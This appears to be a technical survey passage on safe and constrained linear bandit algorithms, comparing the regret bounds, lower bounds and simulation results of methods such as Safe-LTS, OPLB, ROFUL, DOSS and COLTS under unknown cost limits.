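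The exact calculation gives expected regret of at least T^(2/3)/4 when m = 0, the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, and the risk of ever breaking the limit is 5%. Safe-LUCB's dependence on T is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

The same rate appears in *partial monitoring*, the study of learners that don't directly observe the losses they are trying to reduce. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) classifies finite games of this type by worst-case regret. After n rounds, the regret is of order √n if the learner can compare good actions while playing only good ones, and of order n^(2/3) if it has to play clearly worse actions to compare them. In the example above, x₂ is such an action because it is useful only as a test.

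If the learner could measure the limited quantity, this difficulty would disappear, because a learner playing close to (1, 0) would see (1 + m)·x₁ plus noise and could estimate m directly. In online convex optimisation, where the loss function can change from round to round, *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (2021) also obtained regret of order T^(2/3), although its learner measures the constraint. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, reduced the regret to order √T under the same assumptions.

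Later work on safe bandits has mostly given the learner these measurements. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* kept the two phases of Safe-LUCB but let the learner observe the constraint in both. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) still assumes noisy measurements of every constrained quantity and a known safe action with positive slack.

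## 2019 to 2021: restoring optimism inside a pessimistic safe set

Safe-LUCB begins with random safe actions because ordinary optimism can fail when the pessimistic safe set leaves out the best action. Two groups soon found that a learner that also observes noisy costs can skip this random phase if it is more optimistic about rewards than it would be without a cost limit. The extra optimism needed depends on how far the known safe action's cost is below the limit. Regret is then of order √T, even if the best action's cost equals the limit.

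In both groups' models, action x has reward ⟨x, θ⟩ and cost ⟨x, μ⟩, where θ and μ are separate unknown vectors. After each round the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost for its action. The expected cost must not exceed τ.

### Safe-LTS: Thompson sampling with a wider spread

Moradipari and colleagues built their 2019 algorithm, Safe-LTS, on Thompson sampling. They assume a convex action set that contains the zero action. Doing nothing costs nothing, so the slack of the safe action is τ. Each round has four steps:

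1. The learner computes least-squares estimates θ̂ and μ̂ from the rewards and costs so far.
2. It draws a random vector η and sets θ̃ = θ̂ + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η.
3. It forms the pessimistic safe set, which contains every action with ⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β_t √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) ≤ τ.
4. It plays the action in this set with the highest ⟨x, θ̃⟩.

The matrix V_t^(−1/2) makes the noise large in directions the learner has explored little. In round 1, both estimates are zero and the safe set contains only actions of length at most τ/S, where S bounds the length of μ. The learner therefore plays a short action in a random direction. Safe-LUCB's exploration phase consists of similar actions, but Safe-LTS plays them only while its estimates are poor.

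To see how much noise the learner needs, let r* be the reward of the best safe action x*, and let w be the half-width of the confidence interval for its cost. The interval for its reward has the same half-width, because both estimates come from the same actions. Scaling x* by τ/(τ + 2w) gives an action that is certain to pass the cost check, as in the zero-slack analysis of Safe-LUCB.

The shortened action also earns less, so θ̃ has to overrate x* by enough to make up the difference. Under θ̃, the reward of x* is at least r* − w + wz, where z is the component of η in the relevant direction. The shortened action looks at least as good as x* really is if

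(τ/(τ + 2w)) · (r* − w + wz) ≥ r*, or equivalently z ≥ 1 + 2r*/τ.

The half-width w cancels out. A learner that knows little about x* must shorten x* a lot, but the noise in that direction is proportionally large, and both shrink together as data come in. The proof therefore doesn't need the minimum amount of data in every direction that Safe-LUCB's exploration phase provided.

Without a limit, z ≥ 1 is enough. Since the learner doesn't know r*, Safe-LTS uses the bound LS, where L is the greatest length of an action, and requires

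P(z ≥ 1 + 2LS/τ) ≥ p

for some fixed p > 0, whatever the direction. With τ = 0.5 and LS = 1, z must reach 5. If η is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, that happens in 16% of draws. Moradipari and colleagues suggest a variance of 5 instead, which also satisfies the condition, but only with p = 1.3%. The regret bound contains a factor of 1/p, so the larger spread gives the better guarantee.

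Safe-LTS is therefore optimistic with probability at least about p in every round. The proof bounds the loss in all rounds by the uncertainty of the actions that the learner plays when it is optimistic. The total regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches Thompson sampling without a limit. This is √d times the usual bound for optimism, because the random vector has d components and its length grows like √d.

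### Simulations of Safe-LTS

The tests ran for 10,000 rounds with four features and a noise scale of 0.1. Over 20 random problems, the regret of Safe-LTS grew about as fast as that of ordinary Thompson sampling given the full set of safe actions. Safe-LTS did better than Safe-LUCB in a separate two-feature problem where the best action lay exactly on the limit.

Moradipari and colleagues also tried an optimistic algorithm with a confidence ellipsoid enlarged by the factor 1 + 2LS/τ. It did better than Safe-LTS on many problems but badly on one, and they had no proof for it.

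Another variant of Safe-LTS reduced the required spread linearly from 1 + 2LS/τ to zero over the run. It had lower regret than the original, which fits the idea that the learner needs less extra noise as the safe set grows. But the required spread drops below the ordinary requirement of 1 before the run ends (in the last fifth, if the spread starts at 5), so the regret proof no longer applies.

### OPLB: unequal confidence radii

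Pacchiano and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2020 using optimism instead of random sampling. Their algorithm, OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), limits the expected cost of the learner's policy, meaning the average cost of the actions it might draw. The available actions may change from round to round and need not form a convex set, but they always include a safe action x0 with a known cost c0 below τ. Mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

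OPLB keeps one confidence ellipsoid for θ, with radius α_r β_t, and another for μ, with radius α_c β_t. Both multipliers are at least 1, and neither has anything to do with the conservatism parameter α. In each round, OPLB does the following:

1. It computes a pessimistic cost for every policy, the highest expected cost under any vector in the cost set.
2. It keeps the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.
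3. Among these, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward, meaning the highest expected reward under any vector in the reward set.
4. It draws an action from that policy and observes the reward and cost.

The learner already knows that x0 has cost c0, so the cost set only has to cover the directions perpendicular to x0. The pessimistic cost of x0 is therefore exactly c0, and the learner can always play x0 or mix it into another policy.

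The proof must show that the chosen policy's estimated reward is at least r*, the true expected reward of the best permitted policy π*. Let w be the half-width of the cost interval for π* when α_c = 1. If π* passes the cost check, the claim holds because the learner could have chosen π*. If π* fails the check, the proof uses a mixture that follows π* with probability q and plays x0 otherwise.

The true cost of π* is at most τ. The estimate may be too high by w, and the check adds another α_c w, so the pessimistic cost of π* is at most τ + (1 + α_c)w. For the mixture, the pessimistic cost is therefore at most

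(1 − q) c0 + q (τ + (1 + α_c) w).

This equals τ when

q = (τ − c0) / (τ − c0 + (1 + α_c) w),

so the learner can follow π* with at least this probability.

The reward interval for the mixture has a half-width of at least qw before OPLB enlarges it. One such half-width covers a possible error in the estimate, and the other α_r − 1 are surplus. Counting the reward of x0 as zero, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least

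q (r* + (α_r − 1) w).

Substituting q and requiring this to be at least r* gives

(τ − c0)(α_r − 1) w ≥ (1 + α_c) w r*.

As in the analysis of Safe-LTS, w cancels. Since r* is at most 1, it is enough that

1 + α_c ≤ (τ − c0)(α_r − 1).

The policy OPLB chooses has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, which completes the argument.

With τ = 0.5, c0 = 0.1 and α_c = 1, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 0.4(α_r − 1), so α_r must be at least 6. The table shows the effect when π* has a reward of 1 and the safe action has a reward of 0. The last two columns give the mixture's lowest possible optimistic reward.

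| Half-width w | Share of π* in the mixture | Optimistic reward with α_r = 1 | Optimistic reward with α_r = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The learner enlarges only the reward set and leaves the cost set at its normal size, because a larger cost set would further shrink the set of permitted policies. If both sets were enlarged by the same factor (α_r = α_c), the condition would have no solution unless the slack exceeded 1. When the safe action has zero cost and rewards are at most 1, the smallest permitted α_r is 1 + 2/τ, which is also the threshold for z in Safe-LTS.

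### What the extra optimism costs

Once optimism holds, the loss in each round is at most the difference between the chosen policy's optimistic and true rewards, which is at most α_r + 1 half-widths. As in ordinary linear UCB, the half-widths add up to order d√T. A smaller term accounts for the learner's seeing only the action it draws, not the policy's average. With α_c = 1 and α_r = 1 + 2/(τ − c0), the regret of OPLB is of order

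d√T / (τ − c0),

up to logarithmic factors. The slack of the safe action thus measures how hard the problem is. A slack of 0.4 requires α_r = 6, and a slack of 0.05 requires α_r = 41.

If the learner doesn't know c0, it first plays the safe action until it can estimate the slack to within a factor of two. With T = 10,000 rounds, a 1/T² chance of error for each estimate and a slack of 0.4, this takes between about 920 and 3,700 plays. The number of plays grows with the inverse square of the slack, so a slack of 0.05 would require more than the 10,000 rounds available.

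Finding the best policy in each round can also be very hard, as it is for other optimistic algorithms in linear bandits. It is much easier with finitely many unrelated arms.

### OPB: an untested arm in small doses

For K unrelated arms, Pacchiano and colleagues proposed OPB (optimism-pessimism bandit). For each arm a, it computes an upper estimate of the reward and an upper estimate of the cost,

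u_a^r = r̂_a + α_r b_a and u_a^c = ĉ_a + α_c b_a,

where r̂_a and ĉ_a are the observed averages. After T_a plays of the arm, b_a = √(2 log(1/δ′)/T_a), where δ′ is the risk allotted to a single estimate. OPB then chooses the probabilities π_a that maximise Σ π_a u_a^r, subject to Σ π_a u_a^c ≤ τ. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

At least one solution uses no more than two arms. In any mixture of three, the learner can shift probability among the arms until one drops out, without changing the estimated cost or lowering the estimated reward. It therefore only has to compare single arms and pairs, or ten candidates when there are four arms. With m separate limits, a solution needs at most m + 1 arms.

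The learner can include an arm it has never tried by assuming that the arm costs 1, the highest possible value. With τ = 0.5 and c0 = 0.1, it may then play the arm with probability up to

(0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

As printed, OPB gives an untested arm a half-width of zero, as if the learner already knew its cost. Assuming a cost of 1 corrects this. Capping later estimates at 1 also helps. With 10,000 rounds, four arms and a total risk of 0.01, the half-width after one play is 5.8, so without the cap the permitted share would fall from 44% to about 7% or less. If the arm's observed cost averages 0.3, the learner may raise the share above 44% after 68 plays, and may play the arm alone after 830.

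OPB's regret is of order √(KT)/(τ − c0), up to logarithmic factors. Treating the arms as a linear problem with K features would give K√T/(τ − c0).

### When a limit on the average is enough

OPB solves a problem that a strict per-action rule makes impossible, because it lets the learner draw an arm that breaks the limit. In the example, the policy's average cost is at most 0.5 even if the untested arm has a cost of 1, but the learner would then play that arm, at twice the limit, in up to 44% of rounds. Chen and colleagues object that more data need not stop this, because the best permitted policy may include an arm known to be over the limit.

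This is acceptable when costs add up across rounds and no single one does serious damage. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of an app that sends notifications, where the cost is the chance that a customer gets tired of them and opts out. The company mainly cares how many customers it loses in total, so a randomised policy makes sense. A power line is different because an overload can cause a failure that light loads at other times do not repair.

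A policy-level limit is also harder to defend in a clinical trial, the example that *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* uses. Each patient's expected risk is within the limit before the treatment is drawn, so the limit protects each individual in a sense. But a doctor who knew that the drawn treatment exceeded the limit should not give it.

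### The four-armed simulation

Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first arm was known to be safe. They lowered the cost limit τ from 0.8 to 0.2 and averaged the results over ten runs. OPB kept its cost within the limit and approached the best possible reward, but its regret rose as the limit fell.

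Suppose the best arm costs 0.2, there are a million rounds, the total risk is 0.01, and observed costs equal the true means. With a limit of τ = 0.8, the learner can prove that this arm is safe after 118 plays. With τ = 0.2, the arm lies exactly on the limit, so the learner can never prove it safe. The learner may choose the arm with probability 75% after 10,000 plays of it, and 91% after 100,000. In the remaining rounds it plays the safe arm and loses 0.6 each time. The average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the total loss grows like √T.

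The proven bound is again far above the regret a user would see in practice. In this problem, it falls below the regret of always playing the safe arm only after about 145,000 rounds for τ = 0.8 and about 1.6 million for τ = 0.2.

At every limit between 0.2 and 0.8, the best policy in this test is to play only the fourth arm, so the test never covers a problem where the best policy mixes in an arm that exceeds the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues later added random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms, where such mixing can be optimal. Regret again rose as the slack shrank.

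### Is the factor 1/(τ − c0) necessary?

The 2020 paper also gives a lower bound. In the worst case, no algorithm can have regret of smaller order than

max{ √(KT), 1/(τ − c0)² }.

The first term is the usual cost of learning. To obtain the second, Pacchiano and colleagues compare two problems that differ in the cost of one arm. Write s for the slack τ − c0. Apart from the safe arm, which earns 1/8, there is a lucrative arm that earns 1 and costs τ + 2s, and a middling arm that earns 1/2. If the middling arm also costs τ + 2s, the best policy plays the safe arm two thirds of the time and the lucrative arm one third. Each play of the middling arm then takes the place of a lucrative one and loses 1/2. If the middling arm costs only τ − s, it should replace the safe arm. Detecting this difference of 3s takes on the order of 1/s² plays, each of which may lose 1/2. (The printed proof uses rewards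 of up to 4 instead of 1, which changes the constant but not the order.)

This bound is far below OPB's upper bound. For K = 4, T = 1,000,000 and a slack of 0.05, it is of order 2,000, while OPB's upper bound is of order 40,000. The gap resembles the one between BudgetFirst, whose penalty multiplies the regret of UCB, and Conservative UCB, whose penalty is a separate term. Perhaps a better algorithm could make the same improvement here.

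However, a short argument rules that out. Suppose the safe arm earns nothing and a single alternative earns 1. The alternative costs either exactly τ or τ + ε, with ε = 1/√T. If it costs τ + ε, a policy meets the limit only if it plays the alternative with probability at most s/(s + ε). With unit-variance Gaussian noise, the learner cannot reliably tell the two cases apart in T rounds. If it does something with probability 95% in one case, it does the same thing with probability at least 45% in the other.

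A learner that stays safe with probability 95% when the alternative costs τ + ε will therefore hold back throughout the run with probability at least 45% when it costs τ. In that case it loses at least ε/(s + ε) per round. Its expected regret is at least

0.45 · Tε/(s + ε), or about 0.45√T/s

when s is much larger than 1/√T. For a million rounds and a slack of 0.05, that is about 8,800. OPB's dependence on T and on the slack is thus optimal in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

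The worst case arises only when the best policy lies on or very near the limit. If the best policy has more slack, the learner can eventually prove that it is safe and no longer needs the extra optimism, but OPB keeps α_r at its original value. The number of times OPB plays an inferior arm grows roughly with (α_r + 1)², so using α_r = 6 instead of 1 means about twelve times as many such plays. Lowering α_r over time, as in Moradipari and colleagues' variant with shrinking noise, might avoid many of the extra plays, but this would need a proof.

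### The 2024 version

In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano and colleagues made better use of the safe action's reward r0, which the earlier proof had counted as zero. Replacing part of π* with the safe action loses at most 1 − r0 per unit of probability, so the condition becomes

(1 + α_c)(1 − r0) ≤ (τ − c0)(α_r − 1).

If r0 = 0.8 in the example, α_r falls from 6 to 2. The ratio (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) now measures difficulty, and the regret is of order d√T times 1 plus this ratio. A company whose current policy already performs well therefore gives up much less reward for safety. The constraint term in the lower bound becomes (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)². Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether this term's quadratic dependence on the slack is optimal. The argument above gives a larger bound whenever the slack is well above 1/√T.

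The paper also adds LC-LUCB (linear constraint linear UCB), an algorithm for cases in which every action played, and not only the average, must meet the limit. It uses the same unequal radii. Its proof mixes actions instead of their probabilities, so it needs star-convex action sets, which contain those mixtures.

LC-LUCB is easy to run when the action set consists of finitely many line segments that start at the safe action. On each segment, the learner finds the farthest point that passes the cost check. The optimistic reward is a convex function, so it is largest at one end of the permitted part of the segment. With ten segments, the learner compares eleven actions, the safe action and the ten farthest points.

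The regret bound for LC-LUCB is smaller than that for Safe-LTS by a factor of √d, and LC-LUCB also allows the action set to change between rounds. In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS every time. The same was true on random problems with 5 and 10 features. Both sets of simulations used ten runs per setting.

These results cast doubt on one of the 2019 comparisons, in which the optimistic algorithm with an enlarged ellipsoid did badly on one problem. That algorithm is almost the same as LC-LUCB. If Moradipari and colleagues enlarged only the reward set, the 2024 proof covers essentially the same method, and its regret must eventually grow like √T. Its poor result over 10,000 rounds would then show how large the constants can be, not that optimism fails where random sampling succeeds.

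### Rewards and costs that are not linear

For non-linear models, Pacchiano and colleagues add the extra optimism in a different way. Let W be the width of the range of costs that the data still allow for a policy. The learner adds

((1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) · W

to the policy's optimistic reward. To make π* safe, the learner may have to replace a share W/(τ − c0 + W) of it with the safe action, which loses at most 1 − r0 times that share. The bonus on the remaining mixture makes up exactly this loss. It also steers the learner towards policies with uncertain costs, which are the ones it needs to learn about if the safe set is to grow.

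The regret bound depends on the eluder dimension of the possible reward and cost functions. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's value can still be uncertain after the learner has seen the values of all the earlier ones. It is about d for linear functions but can be very large for other classes.

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* removes the eluder dimension from the regret bound while keeping the cost bonus. In each round, its algorithm, CS-UCCB, fits a regression model to all past data and rules out any cost function that differs too much from the fitted one. With finitely many actions, the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm needs no initial exploration phase. The proof requires that any weighted average of two possible cost functions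 is also a possible cost function, and that a small number of functions can closely approximate the whole class.

Both methods limit only the policy's expected cost. When costs are not linear, the cost of a blend may be uninformative about the new action at full strength, and the learner may have no blends to play. The learner may then have no safe way to test some actions that are in fact safe.

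## 2022 to 2026: choosing directions, allowing small violations and limiting realised cost

Safe-LTS and OPLB compensate for a small safe set by overestimating rewards. The learner fixes the amount of overestimation in advance, for the worst case. From 2022, some researchers changed how a strictly safe learner picks its actions, while others let the learner exceed the limit slightly and bounded the total excess. In 2026 Dragazis and Pacchiano made the limit stricter by applying it to the cost a patient actually suffers.

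### ROFUL: an optimistic direction and a safe length

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, consider actions x with reward ⟨x, θ⟩ and cost ⟨x, μ⟩, where the cost must not exceed τ. The learner can shorten any action by any amount, and doing nothing has zero cost. Lengthening an action with positive reward increases its reward, so the best action in any direction with positive reward is the longest safe one. The learner therefore mainly has to choose between directions.

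Their algorithm is called ROFUL, for restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits. In each round it does the following:

1. It forms the optimistic feasible set, which contains every action whose lowest plausible cost is at most τ.
2. In this set, it finds the action x̃ with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.
3. It shortens x̃ until the highest plausible cost is also at most τ, and plays the result.

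For example, let τ be 0.6, and suppose the learner estimates that direction A has a cost of 0.8 per unit of length, give or take 0.2. A is safe up to length 1 if the true cost is 0.6, but only up to length 0.6 if it is 1.0. The learner knows more about direction B, whose longest safe action has a length between 0.70 and 0.75. Both directions look equally rewarding per unit of length.

A learner that applied ordinary optimism inside the pessimistic safe set would choose B, because 0.70 is more than 0.6. ROFUL compares 1 with 0.75, chooses A, and plays it at length 0.6. If A's true cost is 0.7 per unit, later data might narrow the estimated range to between 0.65 and 0.75. The learner could then play A at length 0.8, longer than B could ever be played.

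Shortening loses less reward as the learner gains experience. If w is the half-width of the confidence interval for the cost of the action played, the learner shortens x̃ by a fraction of at most 2w/τ. In the example, w is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 2w/τ is 0.4, which equals the reduction from 1 to 0.6. As in ordinary linear UCB, the half-widths add up to order d√T, so the regret is of order d√T/τ, up to logarithmic factors.

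This is the same order as for algorithms with widened reward bounds, such as LC-LUCB, but the constants differ. ROFUL's regret is at most

2 · (‖θ‖ + S_μ)/τ · β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

where S_μ is the assumed upper limit on the length of μ. With a widened bound, τ + S_θ replaces ‖θ‖ + S_μ, where S_θ is the assumed upper limit on the length of θ. Suppose the user allows for S_θ = 2 but the true length of θ is 0.5, with S_μ = 1 and τ = 0.6. The two sums are then 1.5 for ROFUL and 2.6 for the other method. ROFUL gains when the user has greatly overestimated the possible rewards and the limit is not very strict.

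The simulations are consistent with this. For each of two ranges of τ, Hutchinson and colleagues ran 30 random problems with ten directions. When τ was between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than the algorithm with widened bounds. When τ was between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, but ROFUL's results varied more.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Unknown Safety Constraints and Local Feedback* (2023) also uses extra optimism, but in a harder problem, in which the learner measures a constraint only when its action falls in the region where that constraint applies. The added incentive to explore ensures that the learner visits the relevant regions often enough.

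### When one direction is clearly best

Let Δ be the difference between the reward of the best safe action and the highest reward of any safe action in another direction. If Δ is positive, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction at most

32 S² β_T² d log(1 + T/(λd)) / (τ²Δ²)

times, where S bounds the lengths of both θ and μ. This grows only with the square of log T, although the constants are large as usual. For d = 4, τ = 0.5, Δ = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and R = S = λ = 1, the bound drops below the number of rounds after about 22 million rounds. If the actions fill a ball, neighbouring directions earn almost the same reward and Δ is zero. The result is more useful for a choice between several drugs, each of which a doctor can give at any dose.

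A learner that knows Δ can run ROFUL until it has played one direction more often than the bound allows for a wrong direction. That direction must be the best, so the learner only has to find the safe length. The total regret is of order d²/(τ²Δ) + √T/τ, so the number of features stops mattering for very large T. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the older algorithms improve in the same way, so the improvement comes from having well-separated directions.

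They also propose Safe-PE (safe phased elimination) for finitely many directions. Its phases last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Within a phase, the learner always plays the safe action with the widest confidence interval, whatever rewards it sees. When the phase ends, it drops directions whose estimated rewards are too low and extends the safe lengths of the others.

The learner needs only one interval per direction, because an interval for one action can be rescaled to apply to actions of any other length in the same direction. The regret is of order √(dT)/τ² and depends only logarithmically on the number of directions, but its dependence on τ is worse than ROFUL's. In a test with ten unrelated directions, ROFUL had clearly lower regret, even though its bound is weaker in d. Elimination methods often do worse than UCB in practice, perhaps because they keep measuring mediocre options until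 a phase ends.

### Letting the learner exceed the limit

ROFUL needs a safe action with slack, and even a dose of zero may have none. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, give the example of a drug whose side effects require a proportional dose of a second drug. The limit then has the form

a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0,

and giving neither drug puts the patient exactly on it. A strict learner that starts there cannot explore, because any small change might break the limit.

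In an earlier version of this work, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, had dropped the requirement of strict safety. They measure the total violation,

Σ_t max{0, ⟨X_t, μ⟩ − τ},

so a safe round never makes up for an unsafe one. If the limit is 0.5 and the learner alternates between costs of 0.7 and 0.3, its average cost is exactly 0.5. It would meet a limit on the running average at the end of every second round, but its total violation after 1,000 rounds is 100. They count regret in the same way, so an unsafe action with a high reward cannot make up for a poor one.

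Their algorithm, which the 2024 paper calls DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection), works like ROFUL without the shortening. It plays the best action that might be safe at full length. In the example with directions A and B, it would play A at length 1 and exceed the limit by 0.1. In each round, the reward lost and the violation are each at most the width of a confidence interval, so both totals are of order d√T. The learner doesn't need to be given a safe action, and the bounds don't get worse when slack is small.

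For unrelated arms, Chen and colleagues had already used the same double optimism in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*. Their learner tries arms that a strict per-round rule would forbid, but the number of times it plays unsafe arms grows only with log T.

Two arguments support allowing small violations. First, slightly exceeding a limit on a liver-function score usually makes almost no difference to the patient, and engineers build similar margins into their limits. Second, the limit applies only to the average cost, so noise already makes some outcomes worse than the limit, and a slightly higher average adds little harm.

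These arguments apply to small violations, but a bound on the total does not ensure that each one is small. A total of 10 could mean that a thousand patients were each 0.01 over the limit, or that ten patients were each 1 over. The largest violations are also likely to come early, when the learner knows least. Chen and colleagues accept occasional large violations over a system's long-run operation, which seems reasonable when running a website but not when dosing patients.

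### Why locating the limit costs √T

If the learner knows all the limits and they are linear, the best action is one of the finitely many corners of the safe set, and the learner can find it with regret of order log² T. But Gangrade and colleagues prove that when the learner doesn't know a limit, every algorithm has expected regret or expected violation of at least order √T on some problem with clearly separated corners.

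In the proof, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 in each round. The reward is x, and the cost ax must not exceed 0.25. The best safe x is about 0.5051 if a is 0.495, and about 0.4950 if a is 0.505. With unit-scale noise, 10,000 rounds near x = 0.5 are not enough to distinguish these cases reliably. A learner that always plays 0.5 loses about 50 in reward in the first case and has a total violation of 25 in the second. Increasing x reduces the lost reward but increases the violation, and decreasing x has the opposite effect.

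The same difficulty explains the remaining √T in ROFUL's bound for well-separated directions. Even when the learner knows the right direction, it has to find out how far it can safely go.

Locating a limit is also hard when the only aim is to identify the best safe policy and reward earned while learning does not count. Das, Azize and Basu show in *Safely Optimal* (ICML 2026) that identifying this policy exactly is statistically unstable, and they derive two lower bounds for the problem. Suppose a safe arm costs 0.1, a more rewarding arm costs 0.9, and the policy's average cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy plays the more rewarding arm half the time. If that arm actually costs 0.901, the permitted share falls to 49.94%. A finite amount of data always leaves some uncertainty about the arm's cost, and therefore about the best policy.

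### DOSS loses little reward but stays over the limit

This uncertainty makes a learner lose reward or violate the limits. A strict learner allows no violations, so it only loses reward. Under a mild condition on the limits that meet at the best corner, DOSS loses little reward but accepts more violation: its regret is of order log² T, while its total violation is of order √T.

To see why, suppose the learner wants to maximise x₁ + 2x₂. It knows that 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, but not that x₂ must also be at most 0.5. The best corner is (1, 0.5), which earns 2. Another corner, (0.5, 0.5), earns 1.5. If the learner's uncertainty is ρ, it may place this second corner as far out as (0.5 + ρ, 0.5 + ρ), where the reward is 1.5 + 3ρ. An optimistic learner never plays an action that earns less than 2 − ρ. It can therefore choose the wrong corner only if

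1.5 + 3ρ ≥ 2 − ρ, or equivalently ρ ≥ 1/8.

This mistake stops once the uncertainty falls below 1/8. It happens at most on the order of d² log² T/Γ² times, where Γ is the corresponding threshold for the whole problem, here 1/8.

In all other rounds, the learner has identified the right corner but can only estimate its location. The optimistic estimate places the corner slightly too far out, so the learner's action earns at least as much as the best safe action. This keeps the regret low, but it also puts the learner slightly over the limit in almost every round. The violations shrink roughly like 1/√t but never stop completely.

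Gangrade and colleagues simulated this example 30 times for 10,000 rounds. The average regret was close to zero, and the learner typically chose a wrong corner in far less than 1% of rounds. Violations larger than 0.05 almost stopped after about 5,000 rounds. In general, violations that exceed a tolerance ε add up to order d² log² T/ε, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

A user could use this by giving DOSS a limit ε stricter than the real one. Its usual small violations of the stricter limit would then stay within the real limit, and only larger ones would break it. But the user would lose some reward in every round, and the first rounds would still have no guarantee.

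### Putting a price on cost

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, limit the running total of expected cost instead, so cheap rounds can pay for expensive ones. Their learner keeps a record of its debt,

Q_{t+1} = max{0, Q_t + cost_t − τ + ε_t},

where ε_t is a small margin that shrinks like 1/√t. In each round it plays the action with the highest value of

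optimistic reward − (Q_t/V_t) · cost,

where V_t grows like √t. The ratio Q_t/V_t acts as a price for each unit of cost. It goes up when the learner overspends and comes down again when it saves.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, one action has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and another has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. The learner prefers the first action as long as the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.8. Each play of that action adds to the accumulated excess over the limit, which raises the penalty until the learner prefers the second action. The learner ends up mixing the two, which keeps the total cost under control but gives some patients a treatment whose cost is well over the limit.

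The method requires that some policy meet every limit with a positive margin s, and the learner must know s. With a single limit, regret is of order (1/s + d)√T, up to logarithmic factors. The total violates its limit only during an initial learning period whose length doesn't depend on T, because the margins ε_t add up to order √t and eventually exceed any violation the learner has accumulated. For s = 0.4, the theorem guarantees that the expected total doesn't violate its limit after about 457,000 rounds.

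The period was much shorter in a test with hospital data, where the learner assigned patients to wards. In one typical run, the total violations of the limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources disappeared after 32, 50 and 54 rounds respectively. Liu and colleagues did not use the values of ε_t and V_t that the theorem requires for this test. They also reported that their algorithm had much lower regret than OPB on OPB's four-armed problem, but the two algorithms used different exploration bonuses and met different constraints.

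The main algorithm is given the cost of every action before it chooses one. This suits costs such as ward occupancy, which a hospital can often check beforehand, but not a drug's side effects, which a doctor usually cannot see in advance. A variant for linear costs revealed only after the choice has a similar guarantee, except that the learning period grows with log² T.

The method is about as easy to compute as unconstrained linear UCB, since the only extra step is updating one debt for each limit. This makes it attractive for budgets and capacity, where the total is what matters. It cannot meet a per-round limit, even after the learning period, because the penalty never rules out an individual action that exceeds the limit.

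### Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling

Strict per-round methods need more computation. The pessimistic safe set has a curved boundary, so finding the best action in it takes longer than solving a linear program. The optimistic feasible set in DOSS is not convex, and searching it exactly is NP-hard. ROFUL searches a similar set before it shortens an action.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) avoids these searches with a family of algorithms called COLTS. The learner adds random noise to its estimates of the reward and the costs, then finds the action that would be best if the noisy estimates were true. If the known limits are linear, this only requires solving a linear program.

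The difficulty is choosing the noise. If the learner draws separate noise for the reward and for each of m costs, the best action x* appears both good and safe only if all m + 1 draws favour it. With nine costs and a 28% chance that each draw favours x*, the chance that all ten do is about three in a million.

Gangrade and Saligrama instead draw a single random vector ζ. They add

β_t V_t^(−1/2) ζ

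to the estimated reward vector and subtract the same vector from every estimated cost vector. If ζ makes x* look sufficiently better, it also makes all its costs look lower. One favourable draw is therefore enough, and its probability is at least about 28% for any number of costs. They call this coupled noise.

The perturbed costs may still be too low, so a learner with strict limits cannot play the action it finds without adjusting it. S-COLTS, the version for strict limits, moves the action towards a known safe one until the ordinary confidence bounds show that the mixture is safe. ROFUL uses the same kind of shortening. The learner needs to search only along the line between the two actions. If the slack of the safe action is unknown, the learner first plays that action to estimate the slack, as OPLB does.

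With high probability, S-COLTS never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order

(1 + Δ_0/s) · d^(3/2)√T,

where Δ_0 is the reward that the safe action gives up compared with the best one, and s is its slack. The factor √d beyond the bound for optimistic methods also appears for every other known linear bandit algorithm that is fast to compute.

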